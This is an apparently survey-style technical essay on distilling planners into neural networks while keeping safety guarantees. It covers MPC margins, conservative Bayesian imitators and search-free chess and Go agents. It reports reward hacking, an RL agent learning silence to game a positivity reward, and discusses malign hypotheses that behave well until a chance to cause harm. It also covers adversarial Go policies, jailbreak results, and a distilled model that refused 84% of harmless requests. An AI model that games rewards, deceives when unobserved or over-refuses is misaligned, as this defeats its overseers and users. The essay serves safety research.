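Errors don't compound because the planner can always find a new plan from the state an error leads to. The rest of the old plan, with small corrections, still works. Those corrections shrink the effect of the error by a factor r, below 1, at each later step, so the prediction k steps ahead shifts by at most c·r^k for some constant c. The planner tightens the limits at step k by

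c(1 + r + r² + … + r^(k−1)).

When the system advances one step, the planned state at position k+1 moves to position k, and its tightening falls by c·r^k, which is exactly enough to cover the shift.

Simchowitz and colleagues proved that errors in continuous actions can grow exponentially, but the student in their proof is accurate only in the states the teacher visits. The margin argument requires accuracy in every state the student reaches.

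The reactor planner tolerates an error of 0.0051, about 0.25% of the coolant flow's range. Hertneck and colleagues calculated that an earlier robust design would have tolerated an error of at most 10⁻⁴¹, which no training could achieve.

### Testing whole runs

Hertneck and colleagues first choose η and design the planner, reducing η if no suitable terminal set exists. They then train a network, test it, and retrain it if it fails. For the reactor, they trained a network with about 100 hidden neurons on 1.6 million states from an evenly spaced grid. Unlike the teacher's own runs, the grid gave the student examples close to every state it might reach.

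Each test run lasts until the system enters the terminal set, where the simple controller takes over. The run passes if the student stays within η of the planner at every step. Hoeffding's inequality converts the pass rate into a guarantee. For p independent runs,

probability that the observed and true pass rates differ by t or more ≤ 2 exp(−2pt²).

Estimating the pass rate to within 0.01 with 99% confidence takes ln(200)/(2 × 0.01²), or about 26,500 runs. If all of them pass, the true rate is at least 99% at that confidence level. Some of the reactor runs failed, so Hertneck and colleagues needed more. With their 34,980 runs, the margin of error t is 0.0087, and subtracting it from the observed rate of 0.9987 gives a lower bound of 0.99.

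Hoeffding's inequality gives a loose bound when failures are rare. An exact binomial calculation on the same results gives an upper bound of about 0.2% on the failure rate, instead of 1%. The calculation is simple if there are no failures, because a student with failure rate q passes p runs in a row with probability (1−q)^p. Showing with 99% confidence that q is below one in a million takes about 4.6 million runs without a failure, or 6.6 million if one run fails. Hoeffding's inequality would require 2.6 trillion runs.

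Even 4.6 million runs may require a lot of computing time, because the test calls the slow planner at every step. At 0.71 seconds per call and 100 steps per run, the planner calls would take about ten years on one computer, although many computers could share the work.

Hoeffding's inequality also justifies the stated confidence only for a single test whose size was fixed beforehand, but the procedure lets testers add runs until the bound holds, or retrain and test again. A designer who wants up to ten attempts can use fresh runs for each and require 99.9% confidence every time, which raises the number of runs per attempt from 26,500 to about 38,000.

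In a simulator without noise, testers could count the runs that break a limit without consulting the planner. Comparing the student with the planner is more useful when the real system differs from the simulator, because the margin can cover both that difference and the student's error. Nubert, Köhler and colleagues (2020), in *Safe and Fast Tracking on a Robot Manipulator*, divided their margin between these two sources of error for a real robot arm. They also measured the student's error by its effect on the arm's next state, which matters more directly for safety than the difference between the student's and the planner's actions.

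Nubert and colleagues' network was about 200 times faster than the planner, but it met the closeness test at only about 90% of sampled points. If each step passed independently with that probability, only about one 100-step run in 38,000 would pass at every step, so they do not claim a high-probability guarantee for whole runs. They observed no failures on the real arm, although the network sometimes exceeded the input limits, mainly because of measurement noise and an aggressive feedback term.

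### Bounds that cover every state

Sampling always leaves some starting points uncertified. Alsmeier, Theiner and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning of MPC with Neural Networks*, instead bound the error everywhere by controlling how densely the training data cover the states. Their bound uses Lipschitz constants, which limit how much a policy's action can change per unit of change in the state. If every state lies within a distance δ of some training state, then

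student's error ≤ (L_teacher + L_student) × δ + e,

where e is the student's largest error on the training states. Moving from any state to the nearest training state changes the teacher's action by at most L_teacher × δ and the student's by at most L_student × δ. At the training state itself, the two differ by at most e.

Their simulated pendulum experiment did not apply this guarantee. It used only 350 training states and a planner without a margin, and the two students broke the constraints on about 47% and 40% of steps. The better student had learned to match the slope of the planner's response as well as its actions, which reduced L_student from 384 to 208, so sparser data would be enough for the same bound.

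*Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen, 2026) applies the full method to a simulated reactor with four concentrations. It allows a total error of 0.05, a tenth of the control's range, and reserves 0.01 of that for e. With L_teacher at 3.15 and L_student at 3.5, every state must lie within 0.04/(3.15 + 3.5), or about 0.006, of a training state, which required 6.4 million training states. In 16,000 test decisions, the largest error was 0.0009 and the student never broke a constraint.

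If its inputs are correct, the theorem's guarantee can fail only with probability zero, but some of those inputs are estimates. Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen estimated L_teacher from slopes at 10,000 states and may have missed a steeper slope. Given their training error, the bound would fail if the true L_teacher were above about 4.6. They also estimated the set of safe states from a grid.

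A planner's response can also change abruptly where a different limit starts to constrain it. The theorem therefore requires a nearby training state in the same smooth region, which dense coverage alone does not ensure. The statistical test gives a weaker guarantee, but it has a stated confidence level and does not depend on estimated slopes.

The student can also be an interpolation formula instead of a network. In *Automatic nonlinear MPC approximation with closed-loop guarantees*, Tokmak, Fiedler and colleagues (2023) fitted one to the reactor planner of Hertneck and colleagues, with the same tolerance. This took 10.3 hours instead of 500, though on different hardware. The formula takes 44 microseconds per decision. Its error bound is also deterministic, but relies on a heuristic estimate of how complicated the planner's response is.

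The table compares system sizes and computing times. The hardware differs between rows.

| Source | System | Inputs to the student | Training examples | Teacher, ms per decision | Student, ms per decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hertneck and colleagues | Simulated reactor | 2 | 1.6 million | 710 | 3 |
| Alsmeier and colleagues | Simulated drone | 2 | 1.2 million | 42 | 0.5 |
| Tokmak and colleagues | Simulated plasma device | 3 | 0.8 million | 507 | 0.1 |
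| Alsmeier and colleagues | Simulated reactor | 4 | 6.4 million | 21 | 0.6 |
| Nubert and colleagues | Real robot arm | 11 | 50 million | about 200 | 1 |

Covering every state quickly becomes impractical as the number of inputs grows. Halving the distance between training states requires about 16 times as much data with four inputs and about 2,000 times as much with the arm's 11. Engineers can also verify the trained network directly, as they have done for aircraft collision avoidance. In 2023, Gonzalez Arango and colleagues found no method that unconditionally kept all of a nonlinear planner's guarantees without further optimisation at run time. The 2026 method comes closer, but its guarantee still depends on the estimates and the smoothness condition.

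### What the margin costs

A larger margin makes the student easier to train and the teacher more cautious. For the drone in the table, the planner tolerates thrust errors of up to 3 newtons, on a scale from −30 to 30, and looks 30 steps ahead. By the end of the plan, tightening the limits to allow for these errors has removed 31% of the permitted altitude range and 37% of the permitted speed range. By the same formula, a planner that looked 47 steps ahead would have no permitted speeds left at the end of its plan, so it could never find a valid plan. A planner that also models its own later corrections may need less tightening if those corrections reduce the errors.

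*Stability Certification for Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (Wang, Margellos and Cannon, 2026) avoids the tightening by correcting the network's plan at run time. In a simulation of two water tanks, the network's plans met all constraints from 39% of the states in its dataset, and corrections raised this to 99.9%. A corrected decision took 1.3 milliseconds, compared with 140 milliseconds for the planner. However, the paper's stability theorem requires a bound on the extra cost at every state, and the sampling supports that bound only for most states.

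The statistical guarantee also depends on where the test runs start. Hertneck and colleagues drew starting points uniformly from the planner's feasible set. If some kinds of starting point are 20 times as common in use as in the test, a certified failure rate of 1% could become 20%.

### Agents outside control engineering

The margin argument holds only if the distance between actions can be measured numerically and small changes in an action have small effects. The teacher must also be able to correct those effects faster than new errors add to them. In the reactor, an error of 0.0051 in the coolant flow moves the next state by at most 0.00003, and later actions can undo the change.

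When an agent spends money, its errors are easy to measure in dollars, but it may not be able to get the money back. If the student can overspend by $1 on each of 1,000 purchases, the teacher must plan to spend no more than $4,000 to keep the student within a $5,000 limit. A fixed margin doesn't work here because the errors add up, so the reserve has to grow with the length of the run.

A predictor that blocks dangerous actions can use a margin more easily. Suppose an ideal Bayesian predictor blocks any action with more than a one-in-a-million probability of serious harm, and a student's estimates are always within a factor of two of the ideal ones. If the student blocks every action whose harm it estimates as more likely than one in two million, it will never allow an action that the ideal predictor would block, but it may also block some whose ideal probability is only slightly above one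 in four million. It is hard to ensure that the factor of two always holds, because nobody can cover all possible questions with a grid, and a test on sampled questions may miss rare errors.

Language models choose between separate tokens, and no standard distance between tokens reflects how much harm a swap would do. Replacing "do not" with "do" in an instruction changes very little text but reverses the meaning. A designer could instead look for a teacher that tolerates a few completely wrong actions per run. If the student errs independently on one step in a thousand, a run of 1,000 steps contains more than five errors only about 0.06% of the time. But a network's errors may cluster in similar situations. And where a single wrong action can do irreversible harm, no teacher can tolerate even one such error.

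## Students that hand back to the teacher when unsure

A student can avoid some irreversible mistakes by deferring to the teacher whenever it is unsure. This works only if the teacher can answer in time, which rules out the reactor planner and Solomonoff induction. A human is the most natural teacher for this approach.

### The conservative imitator

The Bayesian imitator of Cohen and colleagues is the main theoretical design of this kind. It starts with a list of candidate teachers, each of which is a complete policy with a prior weight. The list can be infinite. For example, it could contain every program that computes a policy in linear time, with more weight on shorter programs. At each step, the imitator does the following:

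1. It updates the weight of each candidate according to how well that candidate predicted the teacher's past choices. The imitator's own choices don't count, which prevents the self-delusion described earlier.
2. It ranks the candidates by weight and selects a top set. A candidate belongs to this set if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and everything ranked above it. A smaller α admits more candidates, up to a maximum of 1/α.
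3. For each action, it finds the lowest probability that any candidate in the top set gives to that action, and takes the action with that probability.
4. These lowest probabilities usually add up to less than 1. With the leftover probability, it defers and the teacher chooses.

Suppose α is 0.05 and four candidates have weights of 0.60, 0.30, 0.09 and 0.01. The last one misses the top set because 0.01 is less than 0.05 × 1. The other three predict a driver's choice as follows:

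| Candidate | Weight | Probability of going | Probability of stopping |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.60 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| C | 0.09 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Lowest | | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The conservative imitator goes 20% of the time, stops 10% of the time and defers to the teacher the other 70%. An ordinary Bayesian imitator would average the predictions and go about 77% of the time, even if the true teacher were C, who goes only 20% of the time. As long as the true teacher is in the top set, the conservative imitator never chooses an action by itself more often than the true teacher would.

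Deferral can still make a bad action somewhat more likely, because the imitator may take it directly or defer to the teacher, who may then take it. If the imitator defers with probability θ, each action is at most 1 + θ times as likely as when the teacher acts alone.

Cohen and colleagues illustrate the design with a travel agent who recommends restaurants to three clients. Each recommendation has four yes-or-no features, and the agent says yes to each with a probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1, depending on the client. This gives 531,441 candidate teachers. A client leaves if the recommendations so far are more than 100 times as likely under some other set of probabilities as under the one the client wants. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps, with α at 10⁻¹⁴, the imitator asked for help an average of about 487 times per run, and no client left. A client wanted a recommendation on about three-eighths of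 the steps, so the imitator asked for help on about 4% of those steps.

### What the theorems say

The theorems assume realizability, meaning that the true teacher is on the list. The true teacher's prior weight is w, and |A| is the number of possible actions.

The theorem on limited querying adds up the cube of the deferral probability θ over an infinite run. The expected total is at most

s = |A| × (24/w + 12) / α³.

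Deferral may never stop completely, but it has to become rarer.

Another theorem gives a probability of at least 1 − α/w that the true teacher stays in the top set forever, where w is the true teacher's initial weight. The inverse of the teacher's weight starts at 1/w, and its expected value never rises, so the chance that it ever reaches 1/α is at most α/w. The true teacher is in the top set until that happens.

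The last two theorems apply while the true teacher stays in the top set, and they assume that the environment and the teacher respond to an action in the same way whoever chose it. Over t steps, the reverse KL between imitator and teacher grows no faster than t^(2/3), so the average per step falls to zero. And if a bad event has probability p under the teacher, its probability q under the imitator is also limited. The proof shows that

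q × exp(−(t²s/q)^(1/3)) ≤ p.

With two actions, 100 steps, w = 0.01 and α = 0.001, s is about 4.8 × 10¹². The inequality then rules out q = 1 only if p is below about e^(−364,000), or 10^(−158,000). A one-in-a-million disaster is far more likely than that, so the theorem gives no protection against it.

An intermediate result in the proof gives a much better limit for short runs. Each step of the run multiplies the probability of the event by at most 1 + θ, which is at most 2, so q is at most 2¹⁰⁰ × p after 100 steps. This limit is informative for any p below about 10⁻³⁰. With these settings, the theorem's limit is better only for runs longer than about 14 trillion steps.

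There is an additional chance, up to 10% here, that the true teacher drops out of the top set. Setting α to 10⁻⁸ would reduce this chance to one in a million but would make s 10¹⁵ times larger.

The result still holds in principle. As p approaches zero, so does q, and an event that the teacher would never cause has probability zero under the imitator as long as the true teacher stays in the top set. Cohen and colleagues were the first to prove such a result for an environment that never resets. Their proof doesn't assume a limit on how bad an event can be. The imitator may also perform far better than the bounds suggest. In the travel agent example, if the candidates start with equal weights, the query bound s is about 2 × 10⁵⁰, compared with 487 actual queries.

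### How many questions a malign hypothesis can force

Cohen's 2021 forum post *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* presented the imitator as a defence against malign hypotheses, which are candidate models that predict the teacher correctly until a good opportunity to do harm arises. Commenters debated at length how demanding such a defence would be.

Paul Christiano described a hard case with N equally weighted candidates and N decisions. On every decision, exactly one candidate disagrees with the rest. The dissenter is wrong on all but one decision, where it is the true teacher and all the others recommend a catastrophe. The imitator cannot tell when it is facing that decision, so it has to ask the teacher every time. The true teacher's prior weight, w, is 1/N, so the number of queries grows in proportion to 1/w. If describing the teacher takes a trillion bits, and each extra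 bit halves the prior weight, 1/w is 2 to the power of a trillion.

Cohen accepted the worst case but thought it unrealistic. Early on, each answer from the teacher would rule out a large share of the wrong candidates, so the number of queries would grow only with the logarithm of 1/w. The hard phase would begin once most of the remaining wrong candidates were ones that predict well on purpose.

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on infra-Bayesian agents, turned this idea into an algorithm for two actions and deterministic candidates. It assumes that the true teacher has a prior weight of at least δ and that all malign candidates together have at most ε. It discards every candidate with a weight below δ, and then compares the total weight behind each action:

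- If one action leads by more than ε, or has all the remaining weight, the algorithm takes it.
- Otherwise, it asks the teacher and removes every candidate that was wrong.

Malign candidates can change the lead by at most ε, so an action with a larger lead would have won without them. The algorithm asks only when the two sides are nearly equal, so each answer removes about half of the remaining weight. After roughly log(1/ε) queries, the remaining weight is close to ε. Each further query removes at least one candidate with a weight of δ or more, so there can be at most about ε/δ further queries. If ε is one in a million and δ is one in a billion, the algorithm makes about 20 queries and then at most about 1,000 more.

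Christiano agreed that this settled the number of queries for deterministic teachers, and guessed that random ones would need about (ε/δ)². But he thought there was a significant chance that ε/δ is 2¹⁰⁰ or more, because if models are a trillion bits long, it would not be surprising for a malign one to be 100 bits shorter than the intended one. Cohen expected the intended model to be shorter. A malign model has to work out both the truth and when to deviate from it, he argued, so the part that works out the truth should be shorter than the whole model. Christiano replied that a part of a program is not always shorter than the whole, because a short program can generate a long one and then run it.

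Kosoy was more optimistic than Christiano about finding a prior that keeps the ratio small. She proposed one under which a malign hypothesis would gain less weight from explaining why the AI is in a situation worth attacking. Christiano feared that an attacker could exploit any remaining flaw in the prior.

Christiano and Kosoy also disagreed about realizability. Christiano expected that a satisfactory result would have to avoid assuming it. Kosoy hoped that infra-Bayesian hypotheses could avoid the assumption by describing only the parts of reality that the available computing power can model. Christiano was unsure that this would work. He also said that waiting might be dangerous if many aligned systems stopped to ask at the same moment, and that no choice of prior would fix this.

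### Networks that know when to ask

The imitator has to compare many candidates, whereas ordinary training produces one network. Christiano pointed out that running ε/δ hypotheses could multiply the computation needed for each decision by the same factor. In the same discussion, Evan Hubinger argued that gradient descent finds roughly the single most probable model. Training several networks would not give the true set of most probable models either, because networks trained in the same way tend to make the same errors.

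Kosoy suggested training one network on many artificial environments, with a penalty for overconfident predictions and no penalty for asking the teacher. Hubinger doubted that a competitive system could be trained without real-world data, which a deceptive model could use to tell training from deployment. Cohen said his claimed solution applied only to idealised Bayesian reasoning.

Practical methods use simpler signals. Cohen and colleagues describe several that extend DAgger:

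- SafeDAgger, which Jiakai Zhang and Kyunghyun Cho developed for simulated driving in 2017, trains a separate function to predict the student's error. The student asks for help when the predicted error exceeds a threshold.
- EnsembleDAgger, published by Kunal Menda and co-workers in 2019, trains several students and defers when they disagree too much. It also uses the teacher's action if the student's proposal is too far from it, which requires asking the teacher even when the students agree.
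- LazyDAgger, from 2021, modifies SafeDAgger so that the teacher stays in control until the predicted error falls below a second, lower threshold. This interrupts a human teacher less often, but uses more labels in total.

These methods did well in experiments, but the experiments used environments that restart, and none of the methods has a guarantee like the conservative imitator's. They could fail in the earlier road example. Several networks trained on a record with no blocked road may all learn to go every time. They would then agree at the first blocked road, so they would not hand back to the teacher. An error predictor trained on the same record would have no example of the mistake either. The conservative imitator still has candidates that stop at blocked roads, because nothing in the record counts against them. If one of these has enough weight to be in the top set, the imitator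 will not go by itself.

### Restraining a more capable agent

An imitator can also be used to restrain another agent. Developers who train language models by reinforcement learning often penalise the reverse KL divergence between the agent and a "base policy" trained to predict human text. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) shows why this penalty can fail if the base policy only approximates a trusted teacher.

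Suppose the teacher never takes some action and the imitator takes it once in 1,000 times. The forward KL, which training minimises, is only 0.001 nats. But an agent whose objective favours the action can take it every time at a reverse KL of log 1,000, or 6.9 nats, from the imitator, even though its reverse KL from the teacher is infinite.

An ordinary Bayesian imitator is especially easy to exploit in new situations. For every program a Solomonoff inductor considers, there is another that behaves identically until some unprecedented event and then maximises the agent's reward. If the extra instructions take 100 bits, this variant has about 2⁻¹⁰⁰ of the original's weight, and no data from before the event can change that ratio. After the event, the agent can maximise reward for the rest of its run with a one-off addition of about 69 nats to its KL divergence from the imitator. More training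 data barely helps, because simple unprecedented events keep occurring.

Cohen and colleagues looked for a similar effect in practice, using the language model Mixtral as the base policy. The agent played a schoolteacher in a conversation and earned a reward when the pupil's replies sounded positive. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. When allowed to diverge from Mixtral by 20 nats over 256 tokens, the agent learned to say nothing, and the pupil then said nothing too. Most of the divergence came from the first few silences, after which Mixtral itself predicted more silence. With a limit of 10 nats, the agent did the same less reliably.

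A budget of 10 nats is enough to make a behaviour certain if the base policy gives it a probability of about 1 in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher keeps answering with silence in even 1 in 22,000 real conversations, so the agent had probably moved further from human behaviour than its budget suggests. The experiment shows an agent exploiting a simple behaviour that its base policy failed to rule out, but it does not test the theory's assumption that high-reward behaviour is usually simple.

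A conservative imitator removes this loophole. While the true teacher is in the top set, the imitator gives every action at most the teacher's probability. The agent's reverse KL from the imitator is then at least as large as its reverse KL from the teacher, so limiting the first also limits the second. This argument avoids the huge constant s, and the only remaining risk is the α/w chance that the true teacher drops out of the top set. The agent must be able to defer to the teacher, because sometimes no action will satisfy the limit.

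The limit also has to be small. By the earlier reverse KL calculation, a limit of 10 nats would still let a one-in-a-million event reach a probability of about 76%. In 2024, Cohen and colleagues also knew of no practical way to approximate the conservative imitator. They saw ensembles as a possible step, but where a catastrophe is possible, they were reluctant to endorse them without a strong argument that the ensemble covers all the relevant hypotheses.

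### Asking when a situation is unfamiliar

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) describe an agent that doesn't use a Bayesian posterior and instead asks for help when its situation is too far from those it has already asked about. They assume "local generalization", meaning that using the teacher's action from a situation at distance d changes the probability of avoiding catastrophe on that step by at most L × d, for some constant L.

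That assumption is not enough by itself. They prove that if an agent asks on a vanishing share of steps, its probability of catastrophe can approach 1 even when the teacher is perfectly safe. The proof divides the range of situations into many sections, each with its own safe action, so the agent can't use an answer in one section to work out the safe action in another. Suppose there are 10,000 sections, a million steps and 1,000 queries, with L = 1. The agent never asks in at least 9,000 sections and has to guess there, so it is wrong on about 450,000 steps. The average risk on each of those steps is only 0.000025, but the agent's chance of surviving them all is about 1 in 77,000.

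Safety becomes possible if the teacher's policy comes from a known class that is simple enough to learn by standard methods. The agent then limits its number of mistakes by following Hedge, an algorithm that gives more weight to policies that have predicted the teacher well. It occasionally asks the teacher for help at random to keep those weights accurate. To limit the risk from each mistake, it also asks whenever it has not seen the teacher choose the proposed action in a similar situation.

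Over T steps in a space with n dimensions, the added probability of catastrophe is of order T^(−1/(2n+1)), ignoring logarithms, and the number of queries is of order T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)). Both the risk and the share of steps with a query approach zero, but slowly when n is large. With constants ignored as well, the figures for a million steps are:

| Dimensions | Added probability of catastrophe | Share of steps with a query |
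| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1% | 10% |
| 10 | 52% | 72% |

The agent doesn't need to observe how dangerous its actions are, so the same algorithm works for every pattern of risk that satisfies local generalization. Text remains a hard case because no standard measure of distance between texts reflects harm.

An agent can avoid catastrophe by never doing anything useful, so *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) extends the result to agents that must also earn reward, in environments with infinitely many states and no resets. The agent's average reward approaches the teacher's, and the share of steps on which it asks for help approaches zero. Earlier guarantees of this kind, including Kosoy's (2019), required a finite number of states, so that an agent could eventually ask about every one. The new result doesn't require this, but its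 bound on lost reward is of order T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). For n = 10 dimensions and T = 1,000,000 steps, that is about half of the maximum possible reward, again ignoring constants.

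## Safety checks that disappear when planning is replaced by a network

Deferral requires keeping the teacher available, but people usually distil a slow planner so that they can stop running it. In amortised planning, a network learns to output directly the action that a search would have chosen. The heavy search computation happens during training and is spread over all the network's later decisions. The imitation loss usually covers only the action the search chose, but the teacher's safety may depend on the steps that led to that choice.

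| What a search does | What remains in a student that outputs only an action |
| --- | --- |
| Simulates the consequences of each option | A learned link from situations to actions, which may fail in unfamiliar situations |
| Vetoes forbidden actions | A low probability for those actions, but rarely zero |
| Compares alternatives | Nothing explicit, unless training also covers the rejected options |
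| Spends longer on hard cases | The same computation for every decision |
| Leaves a record of the options and their scores | An action without reasons |

### What losing a veto can cost

Suppose a teacher consists of a proposer and a checker. The proposer suggests a hazardous action 2% of the time, the checker misses 1% of those hazards, and the teacher stops safely whenever the checker flags an action. The teacher's hazard rate is then 0.02 × 0.01, or 2 in 10,000.

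Suppose a student imitates this teacher and disagrees with it in only 0.5% of cases. If all of those disagreements are needless stops, the student is no more dangerous than the teacher. But they may well occur where the checker blocked the teacher's proposal, because those cases are rare and look much like the ones where the proposal went ahead. If the student misses about a quarter of the vetoes, it takes a hazardous action in an extra 0.5% of cases, which brings its total rate to 52 in 10,000, or 26 times the teacher's.

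The obvious remedy is to apply the same checker to the student's output. If the checker also misses 1% of the student's hazards, the student's rate falls to about 0.5 in 10,000, which is lower than the teacher's. Any miss rate under 3.8% would keep the student's rate below the teacher's.

However, the student's hazards include the 2 in 10,000 that it copied from the teacher, which the checker has already passed once. If the checker always gives the same verdict on the same action, it will pass them again, so the student can at best match the teacher. The checker may also be worse at spotting the student's new errors than it was at spotting the proposer's. If it misses 10% of the new errors, the total hazard rate is 7 in 10,000.

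### Chess without search

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, distilled the chess engine Stockfish 16 into a transformer with 270 million parameters. They used Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after each legal move in positions from 10 million games, then trained the transformer to predict the resulting 15.3 billion estimates. To play, the transformer scores every legal move and picks the best, without looking further ahead.

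The student reached a grandmaster-level rating in fast online games against humans, but in a tournament between programs it rated 2299 and its teacher 2711. With that gap, the teacher would be expected to take about 91% of the points in games between them. On 10,000 chess puzzles, the student failed 4.6% and the teacher 0.2%, so the student failed 23 times as often.

AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero use a training pattern called expert iteration, which repeats the distillation many times. The network suggests moves, a tree search improves on the suggestions, and the network trains to imitate the result. The next search then starts from better suggestions. Ruoss and colleagues measured both programs with and without search:

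| Program | Network that suggests moves, alone | Network that evaluates positions, alone | With search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |

Even after all that training, the move-suggesting networks were 693 and 566 points weaker than the full programs.

A student can keep some ability to compare alternatives if it learns their values. In a test with smaller networks, one that predicted the value of every legal move solved 83% of puzzles, while one that only copied Stockfish's chosen move solved 66%. Ruoss and colleagues attribute most of the difference to the amount of data, since each position supplies about 30 move values but only one chosen move. Most of those values describe moves the teacher would reject.

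The student also had two faults that needed run-time fixes. A chess game is drawn if the same position occurs three times, but the student's input leaves out the game's history, so the student could repeat a winning position into a draw. Ruoss and colleagues added a rule that scores any such move at 50%. The rule blocks the final repetition, but the student still cannot plan ahead to avoid being forced into one. In easily won positions, many moves also had the same top score, and the student sometimes switched between plans without finishing the game. When its five best moves all scored above 99% and Stockfish agreed, Ruoss and colleagues used Stockfish's choice among them, so the system that played online still relied on its teacher in some positions.

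### What search repaired in Go

Strong average play can also hide weaknesses that an opponent can exploit. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained programs to beat KataGo, a superhuman Go program built on AlphaZero's method. Their first attacker tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. This attacker won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search.

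A hard-coded rule against passing while a pass could still change the result stopped this attack. The attacker lost all 1,000 games against the protected program, which was about as strong as before in normal play. A network distilled from the protected program would have only a learned tendency not to pass early, without the rule.

Wang and colleagues then trained a second attacker against the protected program. It lures KataGo into forming a ring of stones and then captures it. Human amateurs can beat this attacker, but it won every game against KataGo when KataGo did not search, and 95.7% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move. Even when KataGo searched 10 million positions per move, which takes over an hour on a high-end home computer, the attacker won 72% of 50 games.

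Search probably helps so little here because it uses the same network to judge the positions it reaches. KataGo typically rated its chance of winning above 99% until shortly before it lost the ring, often until one move before. A search corrects this misjudgement only if it looks far enough ahead to find the capture.

Search made more difference after further training against such attacks. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) put KataGo through nine rounds of attack and defence. The retrained versions usually beat the attackers they had trained against when they searched at least 16 positions per move, but they still often lost with very little search. A new attacker won 81% of games against the final version when that version searched 512 positions per move, and only 4% when it searched 4,096. Another attacker still won 42% when it searched 65,536.

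Search therefore fixed some weaknesses but not others. A student without search would probably share the weaknesses that remained, and could regain some of those that search had fixed. KataGo's own move-suggesting network is trained to imitate the program's search, and it was the easiest version to beat when it played without search.

### Distilling deliberation into direct answers

A language model that reasons in text before it answers can consider consequences, consult a policy and change course. Developers can shorten or remove this reasoning to save time. In *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (2025), Zhang, Loye and colleagues tested how that affects safety training. They fine-tuned four reasoning models on 1,000 safe responses to harmful requests, along with 100 harmless requests. The safe responses contained long reasoning, short reasoning, a template that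 checks eight categories of harm, or no reasoning and a fixed refusal. The table shows the percentage of unsafe answers each model then gave to 50 harmful questions, asked plainly and through two kinds of attack.

| Model | Before training | Long | Short | Template | None |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 63.3 | 6.7 | 7.3 | 4.0 | 63.3 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 60.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 7.3 | 34.7 |
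| Qwen3-14B | 60.0 | 6.7 | 12.7 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 52.0 | 3.3 | 1.3 | 2.7 | 26.7 |

Short reasoning worked about as well as long reasoning, but removing reasoning altogether left three of the four models much less safe. Qwen3-14B became safest without reasoning, but its score on programming problems fell from 63.9% to 25.9%. The last column shows the effect of training on a stock refusal, so it may exaggerate what a student would lose by learning a teacher's considered answers without the reasoning.

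Students can also copy faults in the reasoning. The long reasoning in the table came from DeepSeek-R1 under a carefully written prompt. When the 7-billion-parameter model was trained on DeepSeek-R1's ordinary safe responses instead, it still failed 38% of the time. Many of those responses rejected the harmful request but wavered over its framing, such as a role the user asked the model to play. The classifier that selected the training data did not flag this as unsafe. In a smaller experiment, filtering out the other risky patterns did not help, but filtering out the wavering as well cut the failure rate from 45% to 21%.

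Training on direct refusals can also make a student worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) report in *ThinkSafe* that it cut Qwen3-0.6B's harmful responses on one benchmark from 66% to 12%, but raised its refusals of harmless requests from 5% to 84%. When they instead trained the model on safety reasoning it had generated itself, it refused 6% of harmless requests, but 34% of its responses on the first benchmark were still harmful.

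*Safety Reasoning with Guidelines* and *Towards Safety Reasoning in LLMs*, both from 2025, report that reasoning improves safety on unfamiliar requests. The first found that models trained on direct refusals handled new attacks better when testers picked the best of several answers, which suggests that the models had relevant knowledge but did not use it reliably. In the second, training with reasoning raised the share of safe responses from 31% to 86% on requests unlike the training data, and generalised better than training on answers alone.

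But visible reasoning may contribute less than it appears to. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) examined four open-weight models. A simple classifier could use a model's internal state at the first token of its reasoning to predict fairly well whether the model would refuse. The outcome rarely changed after the first fifth of the reasoning. Switching reasoning on left the usual outcome unchanged for 70–97% of prompts, and no model improved on both harmful compliance and wrongful refusals. Three models complied more when they reasoned, and the fourth, GPT-OSS-20B, refused more.

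Removing the reasoning would therefore reduce safety only a little in some models, but *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) gives an example where it reduces safety a lot. Under one attack on the reasoning process, GPT-OSS-120B gave unsafe answers on a standard test 35.2% of the time in its fast mode and never in its slow mode. A designer would have to test the particular model with attacks as well as plain requests.

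A student trained on its teacher's reasoning may still be less safe than the teacher. In deliberative alignment, a teacher reasons about requests with a written safety policy in its prompt, and the student learns from the reasoning and answers without seeing the policy. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) tested this with seven teachers and six students in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*. The students learned to reason like their teachers but kept some unsafe habits from before the training. On many of the prompts where a student failed, more than half of eight sampled answers were safe.

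Pathmanathan and Huang therefore restored a comparison of alternatives at run time. Their system generates eight answers and picks the one whose internal representation differs most from the original model's. This reduced successful attacks by 28–35% on average across three benchmarks, but mathematics scores fell by 8% and general knowledge scores by 11%.

### Keeping a check at run time

A shield, or safety filter, tests each action the network proposes and replaces any that fail before the system carries them out. This preserves the planner's ability to reject unsafe actions, and a shield that simulates an action's consequences also preserves some of the planner's lookahead. Some filters for control systems solve an optimisation problem to find the safe action nearest to the proposed one, which can take nearly as long as running the original planner.

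Hose, Köhler and colleagues (2023), in *Approximate non-linear model predictive control with safety-augmented neural networks*, avoid this by always keeping a backup plan ready. Their student outputs a sequence of future actions, as the planner does. At each step, the system does the following:

1. It simulates the student's plan and checks that every state stays within its limits and that the plan ends in the terminal set.
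2. If the plan passes, the system compares its cost with that of the saved backup plan and chooses the cheaper one. If the plan fails, the system uses the backup.
3. It carries out the first action of the chosen plan.
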